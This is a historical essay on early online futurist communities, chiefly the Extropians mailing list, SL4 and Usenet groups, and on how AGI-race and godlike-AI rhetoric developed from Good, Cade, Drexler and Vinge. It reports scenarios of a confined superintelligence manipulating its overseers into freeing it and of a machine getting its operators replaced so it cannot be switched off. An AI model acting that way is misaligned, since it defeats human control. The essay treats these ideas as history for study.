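# Early online futurist communities and the origins of AGI race and godlike-AI rhetoric

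## The online communities and the ideas they inherited

In the 1990s and 2000s, a small number of people used mailing lists, newsgroups and web forums to discuss machines far more intelligent than humans. Many of them were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. They wrote about what engineers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, and about superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Some compared such a mind to a god, and some argued over who would build it first and what the builder could then do to everyone else.

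Heads of AI companies and government officials now talk about a race to AGI and about godlike AI. A similarity between an old post and a recent speech is weak evidence that they got this rhetoric from the online communities, because the poster and the speaker may both have read the same older book. Showing influence requires finding a route from one to the other, such as a founder who read the mailing list or a member whose book reached officials. It also requires knowing what the communities had themselves taken from elsewhere, which was a great deal.

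### Lists, newsgroups and forums

When a subscriber writes to a mailing list's e-mail address, a program sends a copy to every other subscriber. *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* (Dubey, Crabbe and Kantrowitz, 2003) catalogued dozens of AI lists and explained how to join them, usually by e-mailing the server a one-line "subscribe" command. A list's owner could reject applicants, screen messages or remove members.

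*Netnews* (Bellovin, 2023) describes how Bellovin and other graduate students in North Carolina designed Usenet in the autumn of 1979. The network had no owner. Users wrote posts to newsgroups, each devoted to one topic, and each user's machine passed the posts to neighbouring machines, which passed them on. At first the machines connected over dial-up telephone lines. Each post carried a unique identifier so that machines could discard duplicates. Bellovin had expected one or two posts a day from at most 100 sites. By the late 1990s most sites could no longer handle the load, and readers were leaving for the web and for more focused forums.

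A web forum keeps the whole conversation on one site, where visitors read and reply in a browser. It requires the least effort from users, but the posts can vanish when the owner stops paying for the server.

The Extropians mailing list is the main source for the 1990s. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a libertarian transhumanist group named after a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More, a British-born philosopher, ran the institute from his apartment in the Los Angeles area. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a profile of the group in the British newspaper the Observer, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the list. Traffic varied widely. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (NetSurfer, 1994) includes a forwarded count of 24 messages from 21 people in one week, with the remark that the list had gone quiet since a prominent member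 left. The surviving archive of the original list averages roughly 300 messages a week, and a single folder, indexed in *Extropians By Subject*, holds 1,633. The institute's magazine reached more people than the list, with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Two Usenet newsgroups covered related topics. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall founded sci.nanotech in the late 1980s for people interested in building things molecule by molecule, and moderated it for about ten years. comp.ai.philosophy dealt with the philosophical foundations of AI, and Dubey and colleagues still listed it in 2003. Anyone whose site carried a newsgroup could read it, so neither had a membership roll. Nobody can say how large they were.

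Several later mailing lists grew out of the Extropians' list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI who was then 19, announced one for "Singularitarians" in April 1999. The Singularity is the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for people to foresee, and Singularitarians wanted to bring it about. (The covering message is dated 11 April, but some chronologies give March because of an error in the charter.) In the charter, Yudkowsky (1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*) made three complaints about the Extropians' list: it had too little talk of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He wanted "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers to join, and he promised to relax the entry standards for any millionaire with a slight interest. The charter shows that in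 1999 one of the community's most committed members thought it had plenty of brains but almost no money or access, and was already planning to change that.

Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, lasted longer. Its name was short for "Shock Level Four", and it was for people whom the idea of superintelligence no longer shocked. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first e-mail to 6 February 2000, some months before Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out to build a safe superintelligence. SL4 had a moderator, and Yudkowsky's *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. The Extropy Institute lent the chat server for SL4's first live meeting, which suggests that the two groups overlapped. Goertzel started the AGI list in 2004, along with a sister list on the Singularity.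 No reliable subscriber figures are known for SL4 or the AGI list.

The forums drew a broader public. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil launched KurzweilAI.net on 22 February 2001, and the press release *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001) describes its intended audience as the "educated lay public". Kurzweil later claimed that the site had more than 500,000 readers, but that figure covers its articles and newsletter and gives little indication of how many people posted in its forum. The Immortality Institute, which Bruce Klein founded in 2002, ran a forum mainly about life extension. At its 2005 conference, the Singularity Institute gave a talk on AI and existential risk. The size of the Immortality Institute's forum in those years is unknown.

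### What survives, and who the members were

About 256,000 Extropian messages spanning 20 years are now searchable. Some 2,000 people wrote roughly 130,000 of them on the original list over about eight years, and the rest come from its successor, extropy-chat. By one account, the two are separated by a gap of about a year and a half. Most of the web links in the messages no longer work.

The larger gap in the Extropian list's archive is at the beginning. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the list's launch to 1991 and explains that subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so publishing them would require the consent of everyone involved. He wrote that the private period ended in 1998, but conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader pointed out that the public archive held posts from 1996 and 1997. The early posts may well still exist.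 In June 1999 Yudkowsky, believing that five years of messages had been lost, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, because he had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992" and believed that at least a couple of others did too. For outsiders, the record still starts in 1996, apart from scraps that members forwarded elsewhere, so any claim that an Extropian said something first in, say, 1993 rests on memory.

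Usenet posts have been better preserved, mostly because of Google. In December 2001 it added public archives of posts from 1980 to 1995 to the later ones it already offered (Bernstein, *Pointer*, 2003). The volunteers behind comp.ai then stopped keeping their own archive because, Dubey and colleagues wrote, Google did the job so well. SL4's messages were still online as plain web pages in 2011, when a member proposed closing the list. By then the list was getting little but spam, and readers had begun to make private copies of the messages in case the site disappeared.

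Only some of these people were amateurs, though later writers often use the word for all of them. Yudkowsky had no degree and no post, and one of the Extropians whom McClellan met made props for science-fiction films. But McClellan also found computer programmers, researchers and scientists, and one of the regulars was an Apple employee who fixed bugs in the company's Newton handheld computer. Goertzel names Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as an academic field, and the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University among the well-known people behind the movement, but supporting the movement did not necessarily mean posting to its list. Still, some ideas could pass easily from the groups into professional research because a few professionals already took part.

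### Three races and a god

The term "AI race" can mean several things. In a *national race*, countries compete to build AGI first, and the winner gains decisive power. Mark Gubrud wrote about this kind of rivalry in a 1997 paper, as did the AI builder Hugo de Garis later. A *project race* is the same contest between laboratories, companies or groups, whatever their country. In a *technology race*, one technology, such as safe AI, must arrive before a more dangerous one, such as nanotechnology, and there are no rival teams.

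Each kind of race leads to different practical advice. People who believe in a national race want their own government to hurry, while those who believe in a project race want a particular team to win, perhaps against another team in the same city. Those who believe in a technology race could support slowing one field while speeding up another. If an official in 2025 speaks of beating a rival country, an old post about beating nanotechnology is an unlikely source.

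*Godlike imagery* means describing AI in terms people use for a deity, such as all-powerful, all-knowing, saving or judging. It is easy to overcount because the Extropians of 1995 liked the vocabulary of divinity but often applied it to themselves. McClellan reports More's view that with brain implants and robot bodies "we will be as gods", and quotes another Extropian who looked forward to "godlike powers" once people had left their present bodies behind.

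### What was already in print

The central idea came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1959 Good wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

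Good's better-known version dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because an explosion requires that each improvement not be much harder to find than the last, and Good gave no argument that it wouldn't be.

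By 1970 Good was arguing, in remarks Muehlhauser quotes, that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also proposed an association to study the subject, and online groups were doing something like that a generation later.

The idea of a race between nations is just as old. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two superpowers build rival defence computers and lose control of the world to them. In the same year, a writer named Cade presented the idea as a prediction. He argued that only a major national effort could build a superhuman machine, and that a nation that paid for one would want it to guide policy. The nation would then have to either restrict the machine's information, which would spoil its advice, or in effect hand over the government to it. Yet a nation led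 by such an intelligence "would quickly rise to a position of world domination". Cade thought this prospect alone guaranteed that somebody would try, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. Other powers would have to hand control to machines of their own or be ruled by nations that already had. The result would be "a single supreme central authority", which philosophers now call a singleton. Nearly every part of the modern argument was in print 25 years before the Extropians list began.

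However, the fact that someone had an idea first does not show that later writers got it from them. Muehlhauser compiled his timeline in 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute, and chose its entries for their novelty. When a reader complained that he had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for examples from before 1993. The timeline is good evidence that the idea of a national race did not start online, but it gives no reason to think that the Extropians had read Cade.

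They had certainly read Eric Drexler. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected that whichever power led in self-copying machines and advanced AI would be able to overwhelm the rest. He thought a democracy that suppressed the research at home would leave the lead to others. He wanted the democracies to stay in front and to prepare defences before anyone built the weapons, so the book describes both a race between nations and a race between defences and weapons. It also proposed a way to live with superhuman AI, which was to confine it and examine what it produces before using it.

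Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave another reason to hurry to build intelligent machines. He accepted that they threaten human existence, but argued that a culture that stands still will sooner or later meet a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster it cannot handle. Only fast growth, he thought, gives it a chance of lasting. This resembles a technology race, except that the threat comes from nature rather than from a dangerous invention.

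Governments were competing to develop AI years before the Extropians list existed. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that could reason over large stores of knowledge. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck responded with a book that presented the project as a challenge to the rest of the world. The same year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Its main demonstration projects were to be a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Officials in both countries spent heavily because they wanted markets and weapons and feared falling behind. Neither programme depended on a belief in superintelligence.

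### Vinge's 1993 essay

Most of this reached the online groups through one text, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, presented the paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The paper cites Good, Drexler and Moravec among its 30 annotated sources, but not Cade or *Colossus*.

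Vinge opens by forecasting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and says he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might arrive as a computer that is "awake", as a network that wakes up together with its users, through very close links between people and computers, or through biology. The first three depend on hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades.

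He then follows Good in arguing that a greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences on a still shorter time scale. He compares this to evolution, where animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be to people roughly what people are to animals. He calls this point a singularity because beyond it "our models must be discarded". He takes the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it for technical progress in general.

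Vinge does consider that the Singularity may never happen, though he rarely describes what that failure would look like. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, so the computers of the time might be short by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge says, hardware progress should start to level off in the early 2000s and nothing will ever wake up.

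In the passage that matters most for the history of race talk, Vernor Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He writes that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

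Vinge does not say who "someone else" is. It could be a foreign army, a rival firm or an artist with a better tool, so the sentence applies equally to a race between nations and a race between projects. He also gives no example of a ban that was tried and failed; his example of a prohibition comes from the novel *Dune*. He goes on to argue that nobody can control what the race would produce, which makes it less clear why a frightened government would compete for it. The essay contains an answer, though Vinge does not present it as one. Every step before the last benefits whoever takes it, and he expects the last step to surprise even the researchers ("We were just tweaking some parameters").

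Vinge's argument about control replies to Drexler. He describes a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of theirs. Over years of thinking, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also doubts that building rules into the machine's mind would work, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous model. The essay thus uses competition to explain both why bans fail and why cautious developers are at a disadvantage. The second idea has lasted at least as long in AI safety as the first.

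Vinge never argues that the right side should therefore win. He says Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thinks human extinction is possible, and he can imagine worse. At most, he hopes people can influence the starting conditions, as with a small nudge that sets off an avalanche, and he looks for that influence in tools that amplify human intelligence. He has doubts about these tools too, because amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch could turn out kinder than one with an evolutionary past of "fang and talon". A reader who wanted a reason to get there first could take the premise about competition from Vinge, but had to find the promised reward in Drexler or somewhere else. Vinge later came closer to the idea of a national race. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*,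 he repeated that there are very good arguments against research bans, and listed "the chaotic climax of a military arms race" among the ways a sudden takeoff might come.

Vinge refers to gods several times. If rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could work, he writes, people would live in a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and one of his own wishes might be to become one. In his best case, people who choose to stay as they are might seem to be the masters of "godlike slaves". He closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it grows beyond human comprehension. Vinge's gods are often machines, unlike in More's 1995 talk, although he leaves open the possibility that humans could join them.

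The essay was unusually easy to share. A notice at the top allowed anyone to copy or translate all of it in any medium, and NASA kept it on a public server. A slightly different version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. It also went online in Moravec's web directory at Carnegie Mellon. This version keeps the argument about competition and the godlike slaves but leaves out the benevolent gods. The Extropians knew the essay well enough to spend two weeks of September 1998 debating Vinge's ideas.

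## Superintelligence described as a god on the Extropians list, 1996–1999

The Extropians called a superintelligent being a "Power". In his glossary of the movement's terms on the *Transhuman Page*, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg defined a Power as a posthuman entity of tremendous intelligence and capability, which may have become one by "transcending". He credited the word to Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The definition covers both machines and people who have upgraded themselves far enough, so a member who read about "the Powers" could picture a computer, a future self or some mixture of the two.

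In the novel, the laws of physics change with distance from the centre of the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where no machine can become truly intelligent. Farther out that limit disappears, and a civilisation that reaches its singularity can turn into a Power, move to the outermost region and act in ways that those left behind cannot understand. The SF Encyclopedia describes transcended beings in science fiction as usually beyond comprehension, so Vinge was working within a convention. Unlike the God of the Bible, his Powers are numerous, fight and can die. The plot begins when human researchers accidentally wake a hostile Power, the Blight, from an old data archive. It takes over one civilisation after another and kills Old One, a Power that had been investigating it. As Yudkowsky remarked in September 1998, superhuman intelligence in Vinge's earlier stories came from enhancing people,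 and only this novel had Powers that were pure AI.

Members described superintelligences as Powers, or as God, for different purposes. Sometimes they were joking, and sometimes they were indicating how capable a machine could be, without expressing reverence. At other times they were promising that the Powers would rescue people by defeating death and solving whatever problems people could not. The distinction matters because only members who promised rescue were asking others to trust the machine.

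The evidence is a couple of dozen messages, mostly from threads about God or the Singularity, selected from the roughly 32,000 numbered in the archive between November 1996 and March 1999. They show that members used the imagery in each of these ways and how other members answered, but not how common the imagery was.

### The promise of rescue

Yudkowsky made the plainest promises in late 1996, when he was 17. That November, *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. It also offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

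Two weeks later the list was discussing what it would cost to revive cryonics patients, whose bodies companies freeze after death in the hope that future medicine can restore them. Yudkowsky wrote that the cost would be effectively zero, since all this would happen after the Singularity. The thread acquired the title "Singularity-worship". One critic wrote that there is no heaven and there will be no Singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take hard work. Another comment, possibly by the same person, warned of cultishness and passivity. (Yudkowsky's reply addresses More and a "Lyle", probably the list regular Lyle Burkhead, but does not match names to lines.)

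Yudkowsky answered on 2 December that reviving frozen people was "a job for the Powers", or at least for smarter humans. He separated problems that people had to solve before the Singularity, such as how to build an AI, from those they could leave until afterwards, which he said transhuman minds would solve in seconds. As evidence, he described a small program that had once taken him days and kept crashing. He said he had recently fixed it in about fifteen minutes, when his mind was working better, and asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

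This is weak support, because one programmer's good and bad weeks reveal little about minds beyond the human range, and fast debugging gives a Power no reason to want to revive anybody. He answered the charge of passivity better, writing that if transhumans would handle everything else, people had every reason to work on making transhumans.

The next day Damien Sullivan asked what value a Power would put on a human life, and wrote, "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me." Sullivan wrote from a Caltech address under a pen name adapted from Vinge's novel.

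Yudkowsky replied that evening. He argued that a mind organised around goals pursues most of them to serve further goals, as when a person crosses the room for a tissue to stop an itch. Such a mind benefits from asking what justifies each goal. A clever enough one will question all of them and end up looking for a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Because that goal would depend on nothing else, it should be the same for every observer. If human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know it. He concluded that the Powers would be ethical and "won't knock us off", and asked whether that was now atheist enough.

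The argument assumes that a self-justifying goal exists, that a Power that finds the goal will act on it, and that the goal favours keeping people alive. Yudkowsky gave reasons for expecting Powers to search for such a goal, but hardly any for expecting them to find one that suited humans. He said that his belief in the meaning of human lives was "not all faith", and that the rest of his reasons were unpublished. He also wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, then ethically he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Later that month he admitted that he could not disprove the existence of Powers that lacked ethics. A member called Hara Ra quoted the admission and observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

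List members had noticed the resemblance between such hopes and religion by 1996, before scholars studied it. In *MORE ON THE FIGHT AGAINST ENTROPY!*, Burkhead (1996) predicted that a new church would appear that explicitly aimed to make the Apocalypse happen and build the New Jerusalem of the Book of Revelation, though he said he knew of no Christians who thought this way yet. Members' attitudes to religion varied. Burkhead wrote that, unlike Extropians, he did not hold religion in contempt, and More objected that this might separate him from many Extropians but not all.

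By September 1998 Yudkowsky had taken the promise back. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled having been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. He now wrote that this belief had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but no longer thought their ethics ruled out taking people apart for their atoms, which efficiency might require. He was willing to accept that a painful death for himself and the whole human race would be his only reward. He also asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

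So he gave up the idea of a reward but still deferred to superintelligence. In a comment for that month's debate on Vinge, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. If superintelligences exterminated people, he reasoned, they would do so for reasons that an upgraded victim would accept. Religious believers have long said something similar about suffering they cannot explain. Vinge replied that he felt great emotional resonance with the comment and took this as a reason to be careful. He pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true.

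### Jokes and engineering

About twenty-one hours after "Breaker of Dreams", Yudkowsky (1998) posted *Coding A Transhuman AI*, which announced a half-finished manual for building a seed AI, an AI that repeatedly improves its own design until it becomes superintelligent. His alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" and "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence". The contents page has drier headings, including symbols and memory, adaptive code, causality and goals, and "self-swallowing compilers". He thanked More for provoking the work by doubting that an AI of human ability would lead to a superhuman one.

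The titles are jokes, and they work because the document under them is technical. They also express a serious claim that a programmer could build the sort of being that theologians only describe. The announcement contains no promise that this being will save anyone.

*Singularity debate: King James version* (Yudkowsky, 1998), his parody of 18 September, is closer to a pure joke. It retells the month's arguments in numbered verses of mock scripture, in which the Singularity reveals itself to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". Vinge the mathematician learns that it breaks his models. Drexler is promised "material omnipotence". Hanson the economist finds it contrary to every law of economics he knows. Yudkowsky, "because he loved intelligence", exalts it above all other things. Other verses make fun of people who suspect "another apocalypse meme", and of the author for torturing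 his analogy. In the last verse, they are still debating. The parody mocks the debaters' habit of trusting their own field above all others, and is not evidence of worship. It does show that at least one participant could recognise his own devotion and laugh at it.

A February 1999 thread on Extropianism and theology again mixed joking with engineering, but Adrian Spidle was serious. He wrote on 24 February that any technological civilisation that lasts long enough will inevitably produce God. Over the next few days he suggested that this God might control time and so already be at work in the past, and he cited the physicist Frank Tipler's idea that vast computers of the future could bring everyone back to life. This was a promise of rescue from someone other than Yudkowsky. On 28 February Spidle explained that God would emerge from people or their successors once technology had augmented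 their minds and networked them with one another and with every computer and AI, and that mastery of natural law would make this being God. He also hoped to restore "some sense of sacredness to life".

The others mostly wrote about godlike powers without religious reverence. Sandberg thought that a path from humans to something godlike "sounds like a great future, well worth striving for", but he warned that if people thought it inevitable, nobody would do the work. He rejected the time-travelling God because it required many large assumptions, and then jokingly invented a Church of the Fixed Point, whose holy computers had so far calculated truth to two decimal places. In March he compared himself to an all-powerful but ignorant god, because he could change any cell in a computer simulation he was running without knowing everything about it. Here "god" refers to his power over the simulation,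 and the comparison separates omnipotence from omniscience, which another member had found hard to do.

On 25 February Yudkowsky (1999), in *God: Why argue?*, tried to take the romance out of the question altogether. Whether God exists is irrelevant, he argued, because he could think of no practical choice that depends on it. The useful question is whether any entity has the power to do some particular thing. Atheists who try to prove that there is no God are therefore being silly:

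- Finding or creating God is like inventing antigravity. It may turn out to be impossible, but people will keep trying because it would be so useful.
- Nobody can conclude that making a God is impossible from the fact that they personally do not know how.
- Romanticizing this fact is silly, and so is romanticizing God.

This is the clearest case of God as a measure of capability, and it contains no promise of rescue. The comparison with antigravity is weak because antigravity has no goals, so its inventor can decide what to do with it, whereas a God might have plans of its own. Yudkowsky came close to making this point when he noted that most real arguments about God concern its character and what an all-powerful and extremely intelligent being would do, but he used the observation only to advise atheists on debating tactics. J. R. Molloy replied that if God wanted Extropians to argue about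 God, nobody could stop them.

Yudkowsky had used a similar scale in September 1998, when he told list member den Otter that as far as thinking is concerned there are rocks, mortals and "Post-Singularity Entities". He wrote that sorting the mortals by intelligence was as silly as sorting the rocks. This scale puts the entities as far above humans as any god, but Yudkowsky did not assume they would be benevolent. In the same message he worried that trying to control the Singularity might produce something like the Blight, which would scour the Earth bare and then perhaps destroy itself.

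### Whether people could understand a Power

If a Power is as far above people as a god, it seems to follow that they can know nothing about what it will do. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, wanted somebody to test that inference. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and the Extropians list then held an open discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler were invited but did not comment. The debate therefore reflects the views of the list's regulars and a few science-fiction writers more than those of the AI profession.

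Several of the comments attacked the godlike picture directly. Sandberg complained that discussions of the Singularity tended to stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything beyond it, just as some believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the idea in this way. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher also on the list, argued that if nothing about the world after the Singularity can be known, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could know quite a lot, because a superintelligence would have whatever values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He considered a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches perfectly possible, though he could not see why anybody would build it.

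Hal Finney, a programmer, made the most careful argument against the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible to humans. *Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?* (Finney, 1998) starts from the popular analogy that people will understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about people. Finney replied that insects may not understand anything at all, so the analogy needs a sense of "understanding" that could apply to an insect. He proposed the model of the world that evolution has built into an insect's behaviour, such as a butterfly's model of where flowers are and what to flee.

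This model should be judged at the level of detail it tries to capture, and Finney thought it worked fairly well for humans at that level. Butterflies avoid large animals, and the rule works with humans because some of the people who approach butterflies want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived around people without knowing what people think. By analogy, humans could predict some simple things about posthumans while missing almost everything in their mental lives. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be a prediction of this simple kind. Selection would apply to Powers as it does to butterflies, because those that failed to get resources or copy themselves would be outnumbered by those that succeeded.

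Hanson had already objected to the analogy when Finney first posted it in July. People have little use for ants and usually kill them when they can. Hanson argued that this is because nobody can bargain with an ant. If people could offer ants a cup of syrup for clearing the dust from a chalked area, they would love ants, and the ants' future would be assured. Software is even dumber than ants but has better prospects, because programmers can tell it what to do. Humans can take instructions too, Hanson wrote, so transhumans would find them useless only if humans could not do the job or a competitor could do it more cheaply. This argument would not reassure a worker whose wage falls below the cost of food.

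Finney's argument has other weak points. His examples are all insects that survived near people, so they leave out species that people wiped out by draining a marsh. The butterfly's rule works because large animals have chased butterflies for millions of years. A moth's built-in model fails at an electric lamp because the lamp is new, and superintelligence would also be new to people. Even a correct prediction may not help, since a roach that rightly runs from a human foot may still die of the poison behind the stove.

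However, the analogy understates what people can do, because a human who meets something new can revise their model of the world, unlike an insect that meets a lamp. Hanson made this point about Vinge's claim that people would be like goldfish to posthumans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything, whereas a mind with general language can follow an explanation of almost any other mind. Sullivan had reached a similar view in 1996 from computer science. A simple programming language can lack abilities that a more general one has, but a language that can express every possible computation has no more abilities to gain. If human minds are already general in this sense, Powers would be much better at inventing things, but people could still understand the results, at least in principle. That understanding could still come too late to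 act on, for example if someone needed a century to follow a plan that would be carried out next week. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

Hanson also applied ordinary economics to the speed of the change. Yudkowsky had given an illustration in which computers as capable as humans take over the work of improving computers and double their own speed in two years. Running twice as fast, they complete the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. Their speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

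Like Good's intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky's sum depends on improvements not getting much harder to find. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, every doubling takes two years, and no explosion occurs. Hanson gave reasons to expect rising difficulty. The number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century, yet he believed that doubling times had not shrunk to match, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also argued that schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling adds less. Faster thinking, in his view, lowers the cost of some kinds of production only once, so output jumps but its growth rate does not permanently rise. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum only as an introduction to positive feedback, and that it left out improvements in the quality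 of thought, which he considered more important than speed. The result depends on how quickly the work gets harder, and neither of them had evidence about that.

Finney did not share all of Hanson's doubts. He thought it plausible that if computers became millions of times more powerful than all human brains together, problem-solving ability would increase by a similar factor. He could accept that such minds would be immensely powerful, but he objected to the idea that they would be completely mysterious.

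Economic analysis also works best when many buyers, sellers and rivals constrain one another, because this makes their behaviour predictable. Bostrom expected economic rationality to explain a good deal about superintelligences if several independent ones competed, but he suspected that there might be only one. Competition would not constrain a Power without rivals, so predicting its behaviour would require knowing what it wanted.

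### Den Otter's objection

Yudkowsky had argued that humanity needed some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon and could not be choosy about which. Den Otter replied on 25 March 1999 that any Power "which isn't you" is an unacceptable threat, and he did not think it mattered much what the Power wanted. He wrote that no human can predict a Power and that "you are 100% at its mercy, as you would be if God existed". He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of war with nanotechnology and underestimated the danger of Powers. He described the difference as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys", since he saw nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people.

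Den Otter also used God as a measure of capability, but he treated the comparison as a reason not to build a superintelligence. He took the gap between people and Powers as seriously as Yudkowsky did, but saw nothing in it to look forward to. He preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and expected every libertarian and anarchist to agree. If trouble came early, he wanted to be on Mars, working on uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

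Den Otter's objection depends on Powers being stronger than people, and neither Finney's point about insects nor Hanson's economic argument removed that difference. Finney and Hanson had given reasons to doubt his claim that Powers are completely unpredictable, but the objection holds without it, since a prisoner who can predict a guard's every move may still be at the guard's mercy. People would be safer with a Power that had good values, as Bostrom's comment implies, but they would still have no way to correct it if its makers had got the values wrong.

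Den Otter's remedy is harder to defend. In September 1998 he still wrote of what "we" could achieve, and wanted transhumanists to acquire wealth, set up a research facility and create superintelligence by gradually augmenting humans rather than from AIs. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. By March 1999 den Otter had ruled out other humans too, and concluded that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. But everyone else on the list could rule out den Otter for the same reason, and if they all followed his advice, each of them would have to become the first Power or stop the others from becoming it.

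## Arguments about who would build it first, 1997–1999

Den Otter feared anyone who might become a Power before he did. Two years earlier, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had described a similar fear between countries in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He wrote it for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and studies its dangers. The paper contains the first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", which AI researchers coined again some years later, apparently independently.

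Gubrud defined the phrase by what such a system could do for an economy or an army. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

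### Why equals would attack each other

American military planners of the time expected a "global peer competitor" to appear between 2005 and 2025, and they proposed to stay ahead of it. Gubrud thought they were assuming that this competitor would not advance too. The 1991 war against Iraq, which the Pentagon celebrated as proof of its new weapons, did not show what would happen in a war between equals, because Iraq had no allies and its technology was a generation behind.

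In his own answer, Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one. He argued that self-replicating factories would make both unstable.

He supposed that an assembler, the molecular machine Drexler had proposed, might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. A country that starts one generation late then has half as many assemblers as its rival, and one that starts an hour late, or four generations, has a sixteenth as many. The gap closes only when both sides run short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. The leader therefore has very little time to use its advantage, and the other side cannot safely wait to learn what the leader intends.

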